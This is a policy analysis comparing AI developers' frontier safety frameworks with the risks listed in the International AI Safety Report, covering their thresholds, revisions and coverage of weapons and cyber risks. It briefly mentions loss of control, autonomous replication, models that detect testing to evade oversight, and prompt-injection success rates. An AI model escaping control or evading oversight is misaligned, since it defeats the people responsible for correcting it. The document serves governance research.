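# How AI companies' safety frameworks compare with the risks named in the International AI Safety Report

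## The Report's three classes of risk and the companies' frameworks

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how people can manage that harm. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The companies that build the most capable of these systems publish safety frameworks, with names like *Responsible Scaling Policy* or *Preparedness Framework*, that set out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find one. Scientists drew up the Report's list of risks at the request of governments, while each company drew up its own list. A company has promised to act on the Report's risks that are also on its own list, but any promise to act on the others has to come from elsewhere, and there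 may be none.

Governments asked for the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short Key Updates in October and November 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process, more than 30 people, many from universities and research institutes, write the text. A much larger circle then reads it in draft: senior researchers, civil society groups, companies, and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, among them the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel gives technical feedback only, and the writers have full discretion over the content. Eight of the twelve companies that have published a framework were among the industry reviewers. (Amazon,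 Magic, NVIDIA and xAI were not.)

The International AI Safety Report describes risks and assesses the evidence for them, but it makes no policy recommendations. If a company's framework omits a risk the Report describes, such as job losses, the omission shows a difference in coverage, not that the company has broken a rule or a promise.

### Three classes, eight risks

The International AI Safety Report lists four risks under malicious use, which is harm that someone intentionally uses AI to cause. Criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. People can also use AI to shift what others believe, which the Report calls "influence and manipulation". Attackers use AI to find flaws in software and to write malicious code. AI can also supply knowledge, up to expert-level laboratory instructions, that helps someone make a biological or chemical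 weapon.

Malfunctions can happen without anyone intending harm. Reliability failures are the everyday kind, such as invented facts, faulty code, misleading advice, or tasks botched by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own with little human oversight. Loss of control is the extreme kind, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

Systemic risks, in the Report's sense, come from the wide use of capable AI across society and the economy, even when no single user or model does anything wrong. The 2026 edition names two: effects on the labour market, such as lost jobs and lower wages, and risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Under autonomy, it discusses weaker critical thinking, trusting AI output without checking it, and companion apps, where a small share of users show signs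 of growing loneliness.

The Report's three classes group risks by where the harm comes from, while the companies mostly group them by what a model can do, so the categories don't match exactly. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous if a criminal directs it (malicious use) and also if it acts against its operators' wishes (loss of control), but a company will usually test that ability once, under "cybersecurity". Half of the twelve frameworks in the Report's table include automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, but the Report's chapter on risks has no separate heading for it. The Report discusses it as something that might speed up progress before 2030.

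The risks can also sensibly be divided in other ways. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a review for the World Internet Conference, uses five groups: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. It puts loss of control in the last group, along with deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. That group is close to most of the companies' approach because it is defined by how bad the outcome could be. The Report's classes do not separate risks by severity, so a chatbot that invents a legal citation and an AI system that escapes human control both count as malfunctions.

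### Why the edition matters

The January 2025 edition listed thirteen risks, compared with eight in the February 2026 edition. Its four risks from malicious use were essentially the same. Under malfunctions, it listed reliability, bias and loss of control. Its six systemic risks concerned the labour market, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration (with the single points of failure that come from relying on a few models), the environment, privacy, and copyright infringement. Six of the thirteen risks have no section of their own in the newer edition, which added a section on human autonomy.

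Bengio and colleagues say that, after consultation, they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their first reason is that scientific understanding is weakest there, so a careful review is most useful to governments that must choose between acting too early and waiting too long. Their second is that other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations, can take up the broader social concerns. Neither reason implies that bias or energy use has stopped being a problem.

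The Report's cut from thirteen risks in 2025 to eight in 2026 matters a good deal for a comparison with the frameworks, though. Companies wrote their frameworks for their most advanced models, so narrowing the Report to the frontier brought it closer to the frameworks. Meta's first framework, for example, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its coverage would have risen from two risks in thirteen (15%) to two in eight (25%) without any change to the framework itself.

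Using only the newer list can also hide what the frameworks cover. NVIDIA's framework includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's includes outputs that lead to an illegal discriminatory result. Both companies therefore address bias, which has an entry in the 2025 edition but not in the 2026 edition. The eight risks of 2026 are the better basis for a comparison because they are current, but the six older ones still belong in it, labeled with their year.

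The word "systemic" can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses it differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. In the EU sense, systemic risks are specific to the most capable of those models and include weapons and cyberattacks. Much of what the Report calls malicious use is therefore systemic risk under the Act, while job losses, the Report's leading example of systemic risk, fit the legal term poorly. Several companies now write with the EU in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, uses "systemic risks" in the EU sense, and xAI's framework of June 2026 uses "systemic risk acceptance criteria" in much the same way. Anyone who searches these texts for "systemic" to find out what they say about employment will find many passages about the EU's category instead. It is safer to call the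 legal category "EU systemic risk" and keep "systemic risk" for the Report's.

### What a framework is

A framework, which the Report calls a Frontier AI Safety Framework, is a developer's published policy for identifying and managing serious risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish a framework, and four more signed later. Seven companies published their first frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the next summit, in Paris. By December 2025, when METR updated its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework.

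Most frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards the company promised in advance. Bengio and colleagues call this an if-then commitment. To set a threshold, the company picks a danger and works out what a model would have to be able to do to bring it about. It then tests its models for that ability. The safeguards may be filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model, or tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. METR also found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight.

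OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example of an if-then commitment in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a model at Critical needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and paused work on it. More testing confirmed that it was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the model can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This triggered a stronger set of safeguards, for the first time at the Critical level.

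An if-then commitment works only for a danger that a company can express as an ability, such as finding software flaws, and test for in a model. It's much harder to say what score, on what test, would make a model count as a threat to the labour market.

### The twelve frameworks as they stand

The Report's table of frameworks lists the same twelve developers as METR's. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of each framework. Most of the dates below come from that collection, whose latest entries are from July 2026. The collection agrees with the version lists on Anthropic's website and on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page.

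| Developer | Framework | Current version | Date | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | First version | February 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 2026 | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2, July 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 1.0 | February 2025 | |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | First version | February 2025 | |
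| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 2026 | |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 1.0 | July 2024 | |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | April 2026 | Replaced the Frontier AI Framework, 1.1 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 edition | February 2026 | |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2.0 | July 2026 | |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | First version | February 2025 | |
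| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 2025 | Rewrite announced August 2026; separate Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 2026 edition | June 2026 | Formerly the Risk Management Framework |

The Report's table is less than a year old, but it is already out of date for six of the twelve companies, which have revised their frameworks in 2026. The differences are substantive. For example, in the table, Meta's response to a model at the "high" risk level is not to release it. Under its April 2026 framework, Meta would deploy such a model with mitigations if it can show that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

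Meta listed that change in its change log, but companies don't always do so clearly. By Zhu's strict measure, the companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes. In March 2025, Meta also replaced the version 1.1 file with an edited one without changing the version number. The edited framework no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it. A comparison therefore has to rely on the current text and its date, rather than on change logs or version numbers.

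OpenAI's entry is the least settled because the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI was still applying version 2 when it classified Astra in September, and no replacement had appeared by early December. Version 2 is therefore the current framework, though perhaps not for long.

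Zhu, counting in or after September 2026, still found only twelve companies with published frameworks. The count covers only frameworks that followed from the Seoul summit, so it could miss a developer outside that process. It also can't include frameworks the public can't read, and the EU's code of practice has signatories send theirs to a regulator, the AI Office. None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a joint set of safety pledges in December 2024, coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, but these are not individual company frameworks with their own thresholds.

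### Tracked, named, elsewhere or absent

A framework can treat each risk in the Report in one of four ways. It *tracks* the risk if it sets a threshold and a response for it, as OpenAI's does for cyberattacks. It *names* the risk if it lists or discusses it without setting a threshold. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed more investigation. (Anthropic dropped the promise to keep such a list in version 3.0, and Zhu found no mention of that in the company's account of the revision.) In the other two cases, the risk appears only in another company document or is absent.

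The third outcome, coverage in another document, is easy to overrate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly addresses catastrophic risk, by which the company means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. But a usage policy only sets rules for customers. Anthropic can forbid someone to run a scam with Claude and close that person's account, but the policy contains no test that a model might fail and no point at which the company would have to hold back a release. Compliance documents provide stronger coverage than usage policies. Anthropic's has included risk tiers for harmful manipulation since March 2026.

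Some frameworks are harder to classify because they don't set explicit capability thresholds. METR found none in those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA as they stood in 2025. Cohere grades risks by likelihood and severity, NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from one to five, and Naver sorts systems into levels of risk. Such a grade works as a threshold only if the company ties a definite response to it for the risk in question, which has to be judged case by case.

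Anthropic's current version raises a different difficulty, because it has one column for what the company plans to do at each threshold and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the second column on its own. For AI that could automate research, the industry column calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by a top-tier state could not do catastrophic harm by stealing the model. In the company column, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, close logging of internal AI development and published reports on risk. This comparison counts only the company column as a response, because Anthropic expects to carry out that plan whatever its competitors do.

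## What the Report itself says about the frameworks

The Report discusses the frameworks in four publications between January 2025 and February 2026, and its coverage grew from a general remark to a table of twelve companies. It describes what the companies promise and plainly criticises some of it, but it never goes through its own list of risks to classify each one as tracked, named or absent in the frameworks.

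### Five frameworks become twelve

The January 2025 edition came out too early to cover most of the frameworks. The writers finished the text in late 2024, and the UK government published it on 29 January 2025. By then five of the twelve companies had a framework: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and OpenAI. The first framework from the other seven companies appeared five days later.

Ledryt's draft Wikipedia article, *International AI Safety Report*, quotes a passage from the edition suggesting that early warning systems and risk management frameworks may ease a dilemma for policymakers, who risk taking unnecessary measures if they act before the evidence is clear and acting too late if they wait. Some of these schemes trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require a developer to show evidence of safety before it releases a model. The passage covers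 company and government plans together and gives no count of either.

The January 2025 edition of the Report still treated the central part of a framework, the risk thresholds that trigger mitigations, as an open problem. The law firm Wiggin's summary of the edition lists "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?" as an open research question. Anthropic had by then been using thresholds for more than a year. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the edition, points out that its treatment of risk mitigation is mainly technical. The Report gave company policies more space later in the year.

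*International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) is about capabilities and doesn't count or survey frameworks, but it reports three cases in which companies added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which combine tighter security against theft of the model with restrictions aimed at CBRN weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for much the same reason. Google DeepMind added mitigations to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after judging that the model had enough technical knowledge to count as an early warning sign.

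These cases are the best evidence in any of the four publications that frameworks can change what a company does. The companies released the models with extra safeguards while the science was still in dispute. One study had found that language models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, but researchers disagreed about whether the models would be much help to a realistic attacker.

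All three cases concern CBRN weapons, though. The same update also reviews cyberattacks, AI companions, the labour market, and the difficulty of overseeing models that can tell when someone is testing them, but it mentions no safeguard that a framework triggered in any of those areas. This is so even for AI companions, where it notes that some services have tens of millions of users and that there are reported cases of self-harm. The omission is only weak evidence that the frameworks triggered no safeguards there, because the update is a short review of capabilities and the survey of company policy came a month later.

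In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gave the first count of companies with frameworks. At least 12 had published or announced one, more than double the number in early 2025. This fits the frameworks' publication dates, by which the number rose from five to twelve. The press release, carried by AAP as *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, also warns that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remains uncertain.

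"More than doubled in 2025" suggests steadier growth than there was. The whole increase came in February, around the Paris summit, and by Zhu's count the number of companies with frameworks hasn't risen since. The summary of the Report's February 2026 edition states that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but the true number is at most eleven, because one of the 12, Magic, has only one version, from July 2024. The Key Update's wording is more reliable.

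The Second Key Update (Bengio et al.) says that frameworks aim to manage "specified risks", mainly CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour by AI, though some developers consider others. It adds that companies commonly aim to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, because a test that failed to do so would underestimate the danger.

### Thresholds without a stated level of risk

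The Second Key Update is more critical of how companies set their thresholds. To set a threshold for risk rather than ability, a company would first decide how much harm it will accept, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills many people. It would then work out how capable a model must be before the chance exceeds that limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Bengio and colleagues find that clear methods are lacking for each of these steps. Many frameworks don't explicitly link an ability to the damage it could do.

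Companies instead pick an ability and a response, which leaves the acceptable level of risk implicit. If a company restricts access once a model has a certain ability, a reader can infer that the company considers open access too dangerous at that point, but not how dangerous. As the Report summarizes it, OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", with no figure for how much more likely the harm must become.

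Leaving the acceptable level of risk implicit affects which risks a framework covers, as well as how strict it is. If a company stated how much expected harm it would accept, it would have to explain why a common, moderate harm such as fraud falls below that level while a rare, catastrophic one lies above it. Without a stated level, it can skip that comparison and leave a risk out without giving a reason that others could check. This conclusion follows from the Report's findings, though the Report doesn't state it.

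Most of the measures in the frameworks are also voluntary. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The companies did best on content provenance, meaning watermarks and other ways to show that an image or text came from AI, and worst on securing model weights.

In the study, companies had their weakest record on weight security. The frameworks depend on it as a standard component, and companies often promise more of it as a model reaches a higher threshold. The strongest record was on watermarks, which hardly figure in the frameworks. Watermarks are most useful against deceptive content, and few frameworks cover that risk. However, the study concerns older promises, and a company might take its own detailed policy more seriously than a pledge it signed alongside others. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes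 from the study only that adherence is likely to vary between companies and domains.

A company can also keep its promise and still fail to stop the harm, because safeguards are imperfect. The Second Key Update gives developer-reported success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. The rates fell across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers with ten attempts still got through about half the time. There is also little sign that companies check their safeguards against real events. The OECD examined 20 organisations in the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme set up by the G7, and found that few systematically test whether their documented controls match real-world outcomes. Other studies cited in the update found that even leading firms with frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents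 to their safety documents.

### The table of twelve frameworks

The February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has the fullest account. It names the same three areas as the main focus, and adds that a minority of frameworks address other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. It also says that several developers widened their frameworks during 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) and autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself and keeping itself running).

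The main addition is a table with a row for each of the twelve companies. Its columns give the framework's name and any version number, the risks it covers, and its tiers of risk, with what the company says it will do at each tier in brackets. The source for each row is the company's own document. (The Report marks references published by an AI company with an asterisk, and all twelve frameworks have one.) The table therefore summarizes the companies' promises and contains no information about whether they carried out their tests or applied their safeguards.

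The column of covered risks uses the companies' own categories, not the Report's. Its entries fall under the eight risks of the 2026 edition as follows.

| Risk in the 2026 edition | Frameworks that list it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | 1 | Cohere (child sexual exploitation) |
| Influence and manipulation | 3 | G42, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | All except Naver |
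| Biological and chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Reliability failures | 1 | Cohere (insecure code) |
| Loss of control | 6 | G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Labour market | 0 | |
| Human autonomy | 0 | |

The table counts Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" and G42's "autonomous operation" as loss of control, which is generous because a system can act on its own without escaping anyone's control. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI have no entry under loss of control but do list automated AI research, so nine of the twelve companies cover at least one of the two. The entries for Cohere, Naver and xAI name malicious use in general and then give examples, so their frameworks may cover more risks than the table shows.

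Coverage is very uneven, even with generous placements. In the caption, the Report describes the frameworks as covering "similar risks (with slight variations)". That is right for weapons and cyberattacks but a poor description of the other risks. Google DeepMind has entries for manipulation and misalignment while Meta has neither, and Cohere's row has little in common with Amazon's.

The column of tiers also needs careful reading because it mixes strong and weak promises. At its Critical tier, OpenAI would halt further development until its safeguards meet the required standard. The entries for NVIDIA and Microsoft include no such halt, even at the top of their scales. NVIDIA's top score requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, and Microsoft's two upper levels require further review and mitigation. The table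 also doesn't consistently separate risks that have a threshold from risks that a company merely lists. It does so only in Anthropic's row, where a note marks cyber operations as "under assessment".

### What the 2026 edition finds missing

The Report briefly criticises the frameworks' scope. It says that they tend to focus on a subset of risk domains, so that some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, "receive less emphasis". The Report's own table suggests that this is an understatement, since neither risk appears in the column of covered risks.

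Intimate imagery, which the Report counts as malicious use, is hard to address with a policy that starts from a company's newest and most capable models. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is a closely related harm, and according to the Second Key Update, the most common tools for making it are modified open-weight image generators, whose weights anyone can download and change. A threshold on the next frontier model would not apply to those tools. Surveillance is a stranger example, because it has no section of its own among the eight risks in the 2026 edition, although privacy had one in the January 2025 edition.

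The Report gives only these two examples, and neither is a systemic risk. Its table shows that none of the twelve companies lists the labour market or human autonomy, but its discussion of the frameworks doesn't mention this. The examples follow a "such as", so the Report doesn't claim they are complete. Still, a reader who relied on that sentence alone would learn about two gaps in the treatment of misuse and privacy, but not that the companies list no systemic risks, one of the Report's three classes.

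A table elsewhere in the same chapter lists seven methods of risk governance, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and risk management frameworks. It defines risk management frameworks as organisational plans that, among other things, reduce gaps in risk coverage. According to the caption, the methods can support the governance of many types of risk at once, including malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. By the Report's account, then, a framework can cover more than weapons, hacking and autonomy, and the companies' frameworks are narrow because the companies wrote them that way.

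The chapter gives a partial answer in its discussion of defence-in-depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that one can hold if another fails. The Report notes that such measures mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less for systemic risks, for which it refers readers to a section on building resilience in society. This distinction makes sense for safeguards like filters, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests can't do much about unemployment. But a framework consists of more than filters. A company could promise to measure its models' effects on employment and publish the results, which would be risk management even if no safeguard on the model followed.

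The Report covers the frameworks' other weaknesses more thoroughly. Frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The table records that Magic and xAI set thresholds by scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), but these scores measure what a model can do, while aviation regulators use a number for how likely a serious accident is. According to the Second Key Update, clear methods for getting from such a score to a likelihood are lacking.

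Outside checks are also scarce. According to the Report, this is because most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little of the information a checker would need, and no standardised external audit exists. The frameworks also don't fully match international standards for risk management. Laws in the EU, California and South Korea have begun to add transparency requirements, but the Report says it is too early to assess their effects in detail.

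The International AI Safety Report calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations in the field now use, but says they "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". It also warns that frameworks alone may not ensure effective risk management, because so much depends on whether and how well companies carry them out. This doubt is unchanged since November 2025, but the Report now gives more reasons for it.

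### How far to rely on the Report's account

The Report carries more weight than any one critic or company on matters of judgement, such as whether the frameworks work, because more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. However, it synthesises other people's research, and its writers did not test any company's compliance themselves. Where they question the frameworks' clarity or thresholds, they rely on separate analyses, some of which score the frameworks one by one. The Report is also not a government statement, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it.

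The companies had a chance to comment on the Report. According to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, industry had no influence over the content, but industry leaders gave valuable input during the review. These statements are compatible because, as the page describes the process, companies could make suggestions and the writers decided what to do with them. Most of the twelve companies also reviewed the 2026 edition, so they could respond to its account of their own policies before it came out. The published text doesn't show which sentences changed as a result.

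The companies don't seem to have controlled the finished chapter, which reports the missing audits, the missing numbers and the uneven record on past promises. The writing group also included Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit that grades companies' risk management. If the reviewers had an effect, it is more likely to be in mild phrases like "less emphasis" than in omitted facts. The writers' remit is a simpler explanation for the mildness. They make no policy recommendations, so they could report that frameworks cover a subset of risks but not that companies ought to cover the rest. Their silence about jobs and human autonomy therefore isn't evidence of approval.

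The table's main factual weakness is its age. Its version numbers were accurate when the writers compiled it, as far as they can be checked against METR's list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which gives versions only for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and agrees with the table on all three. Half of the table's rows are now out of date, and Microsoft's went out of date the month the Report came out. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing Key Updates between editions because the field moves so fast. Company policies now change nearly as fast as the models, but no Key Update seems to have followed the 2026 edition.

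The evidence on that last point is indirect. *Second key update* (2025), a page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources last revised in June 2026, still calls the November 2025 publication the second of two. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, cites the February edition, which they consulted on 21 October.

The Report is easy to confuse with a newer publication from the United Nations panel on AI, because Bengio helps to lead both. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first output, released on 1 July 2026. Bengio chairs the panel jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. The publication's seven domains include economic implications, the environment, human rights, and individual autonomy and child safety, so it covers some of the social concerns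 that were left to others when the Report's scope was narrowed for the 2026 edition. It is not a new edition of the Report and doesn't replace the table of frameworks. A reader who wants to know what a company now promises on a particular risk has to check the company's current text.

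## Malicious use in the frameworks

The companies' frameworks cover the Report's four malicious-use risks unevenly. Nine of the twelve set a threshold for biological or chemical weapons, and eight set one for cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind's framework sets one for manipulation. None sets one for criminal content, which includes fraud, blackmail, non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material.

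| Developer (date of text) | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Influence and manipulation | Criminal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (February 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Tracked | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| Cohere (February 2025) | Absent | Named | Absent | Named |
| G42 (February 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Named | Absent |
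| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Elsewhere |
| Magic (July 2024) | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent |
| Meta (2025 text) | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft (2025 text) | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent |
| Naver (2025 text) | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NVIDIA (February 2025) | Named | Named | Named | Absent |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Tracked | Tracked | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
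| xAI (2025 text) | Tracked | Tracked | Absent | Absent |

A company marked "absent" for a risk may still forbid it in its terms of use. The rows for Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI follow METR's comparison in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All four have since revised their frameworks, so an "absent" there may be out of date. NVIDIA's entries count as named because its risk score rates a whole model, not the model's ability to help with one kind of harm.

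### Biological and chemical weapons

Only Cohere leaves these weapons out altogether. The other companies' thresholds depend mainly on who receives the help and on whether the weapon is already known.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. OpenAI uses the same wording for the upper two tiers of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal compliance.

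Anthropic also has two thresholds. The lower one covers only help with weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage, when the people being helped have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The upper one covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs.

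Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate level for new weapons. A model reaches the framework's critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for help that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

These differences could determine whether a model meets a company's threshold. A model that could help a novice make a known poison that might kill a few dozen people would seem to meet OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's new lower level, but probably not Anthropic's, because the damage would not be catastrophic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper thresholds directly cover a model that is useless to novices but could help a rich, expert team design a new pathogen. Google DeepMind's covers it only if such a team counts as having medium resources.

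Microsoft's 2025 framework, as quoted by METR, used a single scale that combined the user's skill with the novelty of the threat. At Medium, a model gives an expert some help with a known threat. At High, it gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat or to a moderately skilled person with a known one. At Critical, it gives an expert meaningful help with a new and highly dangerous threat, or enables a person with little skill to carry out a known one.

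Companies also have to choose a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, uses a world where the best models are those of 2023. A fixed baseline is important because a company that compared each model with the previous one could find a small increase every time and never reach the threshold, even if the total increase was large.

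The Report's section covers biological and chemical weapons. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI use the wider category of CBRN, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic and G42 have entries only for biological threats.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it made nuclear and radiological risks a research category, meaning an area that might pose severe risks but does not yet meet the company's criteria for a threshold. In its compliance framework, OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Anthropic's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in version 2.2 of its policy but cover only chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4. Anthropic moved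 the full set to a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it says has tiers for each category of risk it covers.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's compliance framework has three cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model may give material technical help to attackers who use known methods, for example in coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A Tier 2 model removes a bottleneck that keeps small groups from attacking at scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

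Much ordinary cybercrime therefore falls in the bottom tier. A model that helps a criminal write malicious code with known techniques poses the risk the Report describes, but its help would not reach the level OpenAI considers substantial.

The upper thresholds have practical effects, as OpenAI's pause in work on Astra showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two developments that made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent throughout training: the early evidence about Astra, and a security incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cyber is also the only category in OpenAI's framework that triggers safeguards against both misalignment and misuse, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out.

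Google DeepMind's framework has only one capability level for cyber risk, with no lower level like the one for CBRN. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company recommends protecting such a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. State attackers might also want to steal the model, but the company argues that stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile, since automated defences and society's adaptation would limit the damage.

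It's hard to say when a model has added "severe" expected harm, because that depends on attackers and defenders as well as on the model. Thresholds can be much more concrete. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, has a cyber tier for models that solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Anyone with the right test could check whether a model meets that threshold. But METR doesn't claim that the template would make the risk acceptable, and a precise threshold can still be set at the wrong level.

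Anthropic is the only leading developer whose main framework has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy only kept cyber operations under assessment, and version 3.4 has no cyber threshold either.

Anthropic covers cyber offence in tiers in its compliance framework, which it published shortly before SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, whereas Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In this case, a risk handled outside the company's main framework may have firmer legal backing than one in it.

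Anthropic also acts on cyber risk in practice. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the model pass risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model and kept its most powerful version for vetted security specialists, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also proposed government rules that month, naming offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that all frontier developers should have to test for. The company clearly regards cyberattacks as potentially catastrophic, but it has no threshold for them in the policy that most people read to find out what it has promised.

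### Influence and manipulation

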